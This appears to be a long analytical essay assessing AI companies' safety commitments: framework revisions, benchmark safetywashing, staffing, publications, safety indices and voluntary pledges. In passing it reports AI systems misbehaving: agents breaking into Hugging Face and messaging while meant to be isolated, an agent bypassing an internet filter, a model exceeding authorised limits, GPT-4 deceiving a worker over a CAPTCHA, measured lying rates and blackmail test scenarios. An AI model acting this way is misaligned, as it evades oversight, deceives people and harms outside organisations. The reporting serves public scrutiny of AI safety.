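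The history of the escape clause partly supports the critics. In 2023 Anthropic made an exception for an extreme emergency but otherwise ruled out competitors' behaviour as an excuse. Williams and Freund explain that the second version of the framework widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 based the whole framework on competitors' behaviour. The promise therefore weakened in stages and was already conditional when Anthropic dropped it.

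A promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because a company that is far ahead can pause without losing its lead. A promise that lapses whenever a rival is close and careless is weak evidence of commitment, because a company that cares little about safety could make it too. The policy still had some effect, since it made Anthropic spend resources building the level 3 safeguards. It seems to have worked as an internal deadline while its demands were moderate, but nobody has seen it restrain the race itself.

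### Counting the changes that companies did not announce

Anthropic at least explained why it removed the pledge. Companies change many smaller commitments in the same documents, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how many of those changes they disclose. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of them had published more than one version. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including new ones.

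Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for example, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Zhu then classified each change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as its list of changes or its blog post. A change was announced if this reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or the group it belonged to, but not what had happened to it. It was silent if the account did not mention the commitment even in general terms.

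"Silent" here means that the companies published the new text but left readers to compare it with the old one themselves.

There are two versions of the silent revision rate, depending on how one treats the partly announced changes. The strict rate counts them as silent and the lenient rate does not:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%
- lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

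The totals come from the eight revisions for which the company published some account.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
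| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu gives it no rate and leaves its 88 material changes out of the totals. Oddly, this means a company can avoid a bad score by explaining nothing. Counting xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

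The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. The strict rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it.

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 was the largest revision in the set. Of its 86 material changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic's account of the revision was by far the longest of the eight, at more than 14,000 words, but it fully announced only 28 of the changes. The other 58 (67%) count as silent on the strict reading, and 27 of those also count as silent on the lenient one.

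Anthropic announced some of the changes, including the end of the pause pledge. It silently dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards at some level not yet known. It also silently moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, which the account of the changes never connected to those commitments. Anthropic also stopped requiring a full assessment whenever a model became notably more capable, which it had defined as four times the effective compute. Zhu counts the end of that requirement as partly announced because Anthropic did announce the new schedule of Risk Reports.

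Anthropic had already weakened its pledge to pause in the 2024 revision. If a model needed level 3 safeguards before they were ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. In its list of changes, Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu's classification is debatable, because version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some circumstances. But someone who read only the list would not have learned that the pledge to pause had changed.

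Other companies' revisions contain similar cases. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. In the second, it kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and its twelve-item list of changes did not include this. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", over the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the example, replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta made a bigger change but was more open about it. It replaced a promise not to release models that posed a high risk with "Deploy with mitigations", and included this in its list of changes.

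A company can solve the problem with fairly little effort by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for version 2.2 and for the updates since 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it fully identified only three. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, though, or whether they make the policy stricter.

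### Why companies announce weaker promises less often

Zhu counted 306 material changes other than additions across the twelve pairs, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. He classed changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, which raises the share, but it is still 70% without those cases. The revisions also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 framework.

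Weakening a commitment sometimes improves it. In 2024 Anthropic went from testing for improvements every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing. Zhu's method also gives every change equal weight, so the loss of a pledge to pause counts the same as Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

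His most striking result is that companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, against 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). The silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were a coin toss, weakenings would have the higher share in at least seven about 3.5% of the time. But the comparison within a single revision can be very rough. OpenAI's revision, for example, contained only two strengthenings.

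Zhu considers two explanations. One is structural secrecy, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a large organisation with many specialists, nobody sees all the small departures from the rules. On this account, the staff who list a framework's changes record what they meant to change, theme by theme, and miss the details. This would explain why a third of the changes were only partly announced, but not why weakenings were announced less fully than other changes. The other explanation is decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan described as a gap between the structure an organisation displays and how it actually behaves. A company that displays its framework to outsiders has a reason to say more about what it has added than about what it has loosened.

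Zhu thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling. He suggests that staff may simply be more eager to write about new measures, and does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, where companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether. But they were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely than a strengthening. Microsoft, for example, reported "adjusting" how often it would update its framework when it weakened that commitment. Such vagueness could be evasive, or it could happen because companies loosen many commitments at once in a general redesign and then describe the redesign. Decoupling would be a more convincing explanation if the companies had left weakenings out entirely.

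The coding also warrants some caution. Claude models made the first pass, repeated it three times and recoded the disputed cases, and two other Claude models checked a sample of fifty. Zhu, who designed the method, reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded anything independently. The models that checked the sample agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. The reviews moved the lenient rate from 53% to 30% and the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate seems more robust. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study, which is awkward, although its revisions came out close to the average.

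### How much the frameworks promise in the first place

A company can keep to its framework for years if the framework requires little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who is in charge.

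Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also calculated that a company copying the best practice of any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So companies could promise much more by adopting one another's practices. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and copying the best practices would give 75%.

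Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For important decisions, including whether to pause, most wrote that they "may consider" an action or would act "as appropriate". At least half the companies scored zero for having an executive dedicated to risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

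These scores rate documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework requires. They also predate version 3.0, so Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced. Still, they help explain why outsiders find it hard to catch a company breaking its framework, since a company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

### The pauses of 2026

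Two companies stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

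In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The attack seems to have been the main reason for the pause. Axios reported the pause under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which suggests that the existing rules were not enough.

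OpenAI's framework may deserve more credit for a narrower step. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the framework's Critical level of cyber risk. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is how an if-then promise should work, with some work stopping when a model may have crossed a threshold and resuming once precautions are in place. But the Hugging Face attack had happened less than a month earlier, and may well have been why OpenAI was so cautious. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model, and two days later it began the release, with the full cyber capabilities reserved for a small group of testers.

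The next pause came within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites. The two reports link the pause to different incidents, but neither traces it to a threshold in OpenAI's framework.

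OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, but planned to stop training before anything went wrong.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that testing can stop a product. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The warning came from a test rather than from a victim. However, the reported fault was in the model's behaviour, while frameworks mostly set their thresholds by capability. OpenAI also had strong reasons to look for this fault, and to worry about releasing a model with it, after a summer in which agents had gone where they should not. Outsiders can't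 tell whether it would have made the same decision a year earlier.

Anthropic's pause also followed incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks.

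Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause about six months earlier, so the pledge cannot explain the decision. A company can evidently stop some of its work without having promised to. But the pauses whose length was reported lasted weeks, and Anthropic's covered only part of its training. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 concerned a pause long enough for careless rivals to take the lead, and none of these episodes tested that.

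Companies may also find it easier to act on an incident than on a threshold. Anthropic's staff could debate for months whether a model had crossed a line in biology, but nobody disputes that a break-in has happened. The disadvantage is that companies act only after the harm is done. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI did not find out until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out.

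## Safety research as evidence: benchmarks, staff and computing power

Safety research should be better evidence that a company is pursuing its mission than a safety framework is, because the company is already paying for the research, while the framework describes what it will do if a danger appears. But outsiders see this research mostly through test scores, estimates of staff numbers and published papers, which are all easy to misread. Much of what makes a model safer also makes it a better product.

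### What a safety score measures

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks miss. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, has the same main title as the 2022 web post that proposed the word, but it makes a narrower, testable charge. In the paper, safetywashing means presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

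They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking by capability score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

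An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows how this works.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 70% |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.35 | 45 | 40% |
| C | 50 | 65 | 0.35 | 50 | 80% |
| D | 60 | 55 | 0.00 | 60 | 60% |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 70 | 50% |

The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so model A's score is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Its knowledge score is also 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. With only two positively correlated tests, the first principal component weights them equally, and the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. For model A this is (−1.5 − 1.5) ÷ √2 = −2.12.

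For n models without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness quiz and the capability score rank the models the same way, except that C and D swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, the squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 0.

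A company that replaces model C with model E can accurately advertise that its truthfulness score rose from 50 to 70, even if it only trained a bigger model. The company can leave out that the new model resists fewer jailbreaks.

The real results varied widely. For comparison, the paper notes that maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college admission tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. It treats correlations below 0.4 as low. For all the safety scores below, higher means safer.

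| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
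| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation could depend as much on the choice of metric as on the subject being measured. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Across language models, one common measure, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. A company could honestly choose either, but would find it much easier to show improvement on the Brier score.

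The paper has weaker evidence about motive. It claims that companies often report such scores to project an image of responsibility, but its only named example is Google DeepMind, which used part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as a safety metric. That part contains control questions that state the answer outright, and scores on it had a 0.77 correlation with capability. The paper calls this use a mistake. It also says that safetywashing can happen without any plan, when people treat whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes as safety research.

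A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If every model scored between 80 and 81 on a safety test, the scores could track capability perfectly and still leave companies little improvement to claim. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to the paper, similarly suggested that what matters is how much a score rises with capability.

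### When safety comes free with capability

One reply is that safety improvements still count when they result from greater capability. If a larger model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients benefit whether its developer was pursuing a safety mission or market share.

The paper answers that greater capability improves some properties and worsens others. As a model's TruthfulQA score rises with capability, the model also gains knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so total risk may not fall. The paper also argues that if a problem shrinks as models grow, capability researchers will take care of it anyway, so safety researchers should work on the problems that will remain.

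Both answers seem right, but they are mainly advice to researchers. Customers pay for capability, so every developer already wants to raise a safety score that rises with it, and a company with no interest in safety would report the same progress. Higher scores may still benefit the public, but they don't help outsiders judge whether a company is committed to safety.

The reply is stronger against critics who take a high correlation as proof that the safety research was fake. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes the ideal as finding training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If a safety team invented a technique that made models more honest as they grew, and every developer adopted it, honesty would correlate strongly with capability, and a table of correlations would make a major success look like safety-washing. Researchers could tell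 the two apart only by training the same model with and without the technique. The paper acknowledges that researchers have tried to make such comparisons the norm, but argues that norms of this kind are too easy to ignore.

### What later tests found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) partly repeated the result with 53 models. They collected scores on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 after removing those that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably. Benchmarks for ethics and bias, among others, agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with one another.

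One question in the bias benchmark BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. The 2024 paper found a strong positive correlation only for the control questions, not for ambiguous ones like this. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

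Desai and colleagues also found that many safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing, such as a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests, ranked the models differently. In one comparison, tests that used another AI model as the judge resembled each other more than tests of the same concept did. Desai and colleagues say this doesn't make the tests bad, since safety may have many separate parts. But it does let a company choose among several respectable tests of "safety" and publish its results on the one it does well on.

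Research on honesty shows how a better test can change the results. In *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers tried to separate lying from being wrong. They first gave a model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. Then they asked it about the same fact several times without pressure, to find out what it believed. They counted the statement made under pressure as a lie only if it contradicted the model's neutral answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Anthropic had earlier described its honesty tests as checking for "accurate and factual information", a standard a model could meet by knowing more.

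Among the ten models with tabulated lying rates, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 27% of cases, and xAI's Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. Anthropic could reasonably cite this in its favour, though a Llama model from Meta, which has not made safety its reason for existing, had the next lowest rate, at 28%.

Results for AI agents fit the 2024 pattern less well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. General knowledge predicted how well models completed ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. It did not consistently predict whether they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios, where the correlation was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. They also cautioned against small samples, because an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with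 a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model can score points on one benchmark, R-Judge, without understanding anything. The benchmark tests whether models can tell which records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and its answers are right 52.7% of the time. The benchmark's main metric, F1, combines these two figures as 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower.

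An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and its top scorer was a small Llama model that was among the weakest on scientific knowledge. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) dealt with this problem in phone-operating agents by counting only cases where the agent took a relevant action. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 both scored about 53% on ordinary phone tasks. When they acted at a risky moment, Claude chose safely 88% of the time and MobileAgent 31%.

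This is encouraging for companies with safety missions, because it suggests that a developer's choices can affect a model's safety separately from its ability. Wang and colleagues similarly found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who made them, though they don't claim that the developer caused the difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, adds that training aimed specifically at safety reduced vulnerability more than general growth in capability would predict.

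### Computing power and staff

The resources a company devotes to safety should be easier to measure than safety itself. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint.

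On paper this was one of the better costly signals any AI company has offered, because every research and product team wants computing power and a fifth of it is a lot to give up. But the pledge is hard to check, since outsiders can't see which jobs a company runs on its computers, or whether it counts a job that makes a model both safer and more useful as safety work. The size of the pledge also depends on the date at which the fifth is measured. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and triples the amount every year. A fifth of today's total is 20 units, which will be about 2% of the 900 units it has in two years.

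When a company dissolves a team, the staff may continue their research elsewhere in the company. But dissolving the team removes the group with the best reason to complain if the company never provides the computing power.

When the companies refused to provide safety staff numbers in 2026, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. In March it estimated that there were 373 such people, 119 of them at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees across the four companies, or about 3%.

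The method could produce a count that was too low or too high. Glass.ai missed anyone whose safety work left no public trace, but it included temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), some of whom were probably not employees.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, while xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, since an engineer who trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests might have the job title "member of technical staff" and never mention safety online. But if safety is part of everyone's job, no headcount could show that a company does too little of it. The companies could have responded with their own figures and a definition of safety work, but none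 did.

Headcount is a poor measure of results. According to the column, about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff did most of the work on its protein-folding system, which won Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. A small safety team could be just as productive if the company acted on its findings. Former employees quoted in the column doubted that companies would do so. They had rarely seen one hold back a model over safety concerns, they said, though they spoke before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote when he quit in February that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

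### What company researchers publish

Published papers at least leave a record that anyone can count. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed everything relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers and sorted them into nine approaches. They also considered which approaches companies had an incentive to pursue, and singled out three as likely gaps:

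- training models to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour
- preventing harm from interactions between AI systems
- designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs of how they will behave

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that included reliability and harm from products already in use. It compared five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) with six US universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Papers were classified by title and abstract with help from an OpenAI model, which gave 383 safety and reliability papers from the companies and 795 from the universities.

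Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies concentrate on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and neglect what happens afterwards. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or invented facts. The figure for universities, which sell no chatbots, was only 6%, so much of the neglect seems to be common to the field or to result from a lack of data. University researchers, unlike the companies, can't see how people use deployed models. Commercial incentives might explain some of the companies' neglect, since a paper showing that a company's chatbot gives bad medical advice could lower sales and be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The companies compare less well with universities on ethics and bias, which Strauss and colleagues say only academics now study.

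In the same data, safety and reliability papers made up roughly 15% to 18% of the companies' generative AI research, against 12% to 13% of the universities'. (These are ranges because the paper's table doesn't make clear whether the count of all papers includes the safety ones.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also each cited far more for this work than any of the universities. So the companies are doing influential safety research, though mostly on models in the laboratory.

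A count of papers leaves out problems that a company discovers but doesn't publish, whether or not it fixes them. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, which often describe what went wrong in testing.

### Two report cards

Two regular indices try to grade companies more broadly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models, including the data, the risks and the effects on society. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, a significant decline from the previous year, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest in the index's history. (Klyman took a job at Google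 in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.)

This index measures whether outsiders can check a company, not whether its models are safe. Still, a company that asks for trust because of its safety mission might be expected to volunteer for it. Seven companies submitted transparency reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which are much less known for warning about catastrophe. Anthropic did not, so the index team had to prepare its report, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that sell to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. Corporate customers can demand answers before they sign a contract, and that pressure may increase openness more than a stated mission does.

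The second index, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), is about safety itself. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of experts to grade nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preventing human extinction or a similar catastrophe), governance, and information sharing. The panel used public material and information from the companies.

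eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the numerical scores for the top three. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta was fourth. One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers.

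The ranking roughly matches the companies' claims, with the three companies best known for their safety missions at the top. This is some evidence that having a safety mission has an effect. But the panel largely judged what companies publish and say, and companies with safety missions publish a lot. Anthropic also came first when Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks. A company could do well in both assessments by publishing excellent policies, even if it ignored them. As eWeek notes, the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

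Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers looked beyond paperwork and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause, which they called "moving the goalposts". The institute's views probably influenced what the index covers. In the previous edition, every company got a D or an F for existential safety, Fortune (2025) reported. A critic who cares mostly about present harms might have left that category out and ranked the companies differently.

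### Findings that embarrass the company

The best evidence in the companies' favour may be the research that makes them look bad, since a company interested only in its image would seem to have little reason to publish it. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-4 that the model had pretended to be visually impaired to try to get a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Anthropic has published accounts of people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. Wang and colleagues took their blackmail scenarios from *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 paper written partly by Anthropic researchers.

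However, such findings can also help a company that warns of danger. A model that schemes in a test suggests that the technology is powerful, the danger is real and the company is looking for it, all of which support the mission. A report on criminals using Claude also shows Anthropic catching them. Publishing such findings harms a safety-minded company less than it would harm a firm that had promised its product was harmless.

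Strauss and colleagues complain that Anthropic's reports on misuse have not led to enough research on preventing harm after release. They also point out that Clio, the company's tool for studying conversations without identifying users, covered people who used its own app but not the business customers who build products on Claude. That limits what Anthropic can find and therefore disclose.

Disclosures about a company's own mistakes are more convincing, because they don't support the mission in the same way. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations. Its own badly configured tests had caused the breaches, and it is hard to see how disclosing this would attract a customer or reassure a regulator. But the timing makes the motive less clear. Hugging Face had disclosed a similar break-in two weeks earlier, and any company running such tests had reason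 to expect questions about its own.

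## Asking for regulation: promises to governments and lobbying over laws

A company that discloses its own mistakes still chooses which ones to disclose. A law can take away that choice, and several frontier developers say they want such a law. Saying so is easy, and a company that supports regulation in general may still try to change or remove particular clauses in a bill. Its position on those clauses is better evidence of what it wants than its speeches are.

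### The White House and Seoul promises

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, made eight promises to the White House about their AI models. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. These were voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires a company to keep. The companies undertook to:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, which the industry calls red-teaming
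- share information about risks
- protect model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society
- support work on problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The July wording applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it barely applied to a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders. The September wording covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

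The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check using public documents. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence that it had met each indicator in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

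The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had also had the least time. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. Three companies got two of the three points, and the two that were neither at the top nor at zero must have got one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, so 17% is the right figure.)

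A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published nothing about it. Some silence is reasonable, since describing defences in detail would help thieves. In other ways the scoring was generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, and Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. One of the more revealing indicators was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, passed, while OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that failed.

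The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but a company would do that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should have to report after six months what they did for each promise, partly so outsiders could see what was new.

Companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says the safety framework was the core of these commitments. They were more specific than most of the White House promises, but they were also voluntary, as British parliamentarians found in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

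### Positions on four laws

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, test them against attacks, secure them, and report serious incidents, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains. American technology companies were among the Act's opponents. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of having worked to weaken strong safety rules in the EU, California, and New York. Readers can partly check this critic's account against Anthropic's public statements about the American bills.

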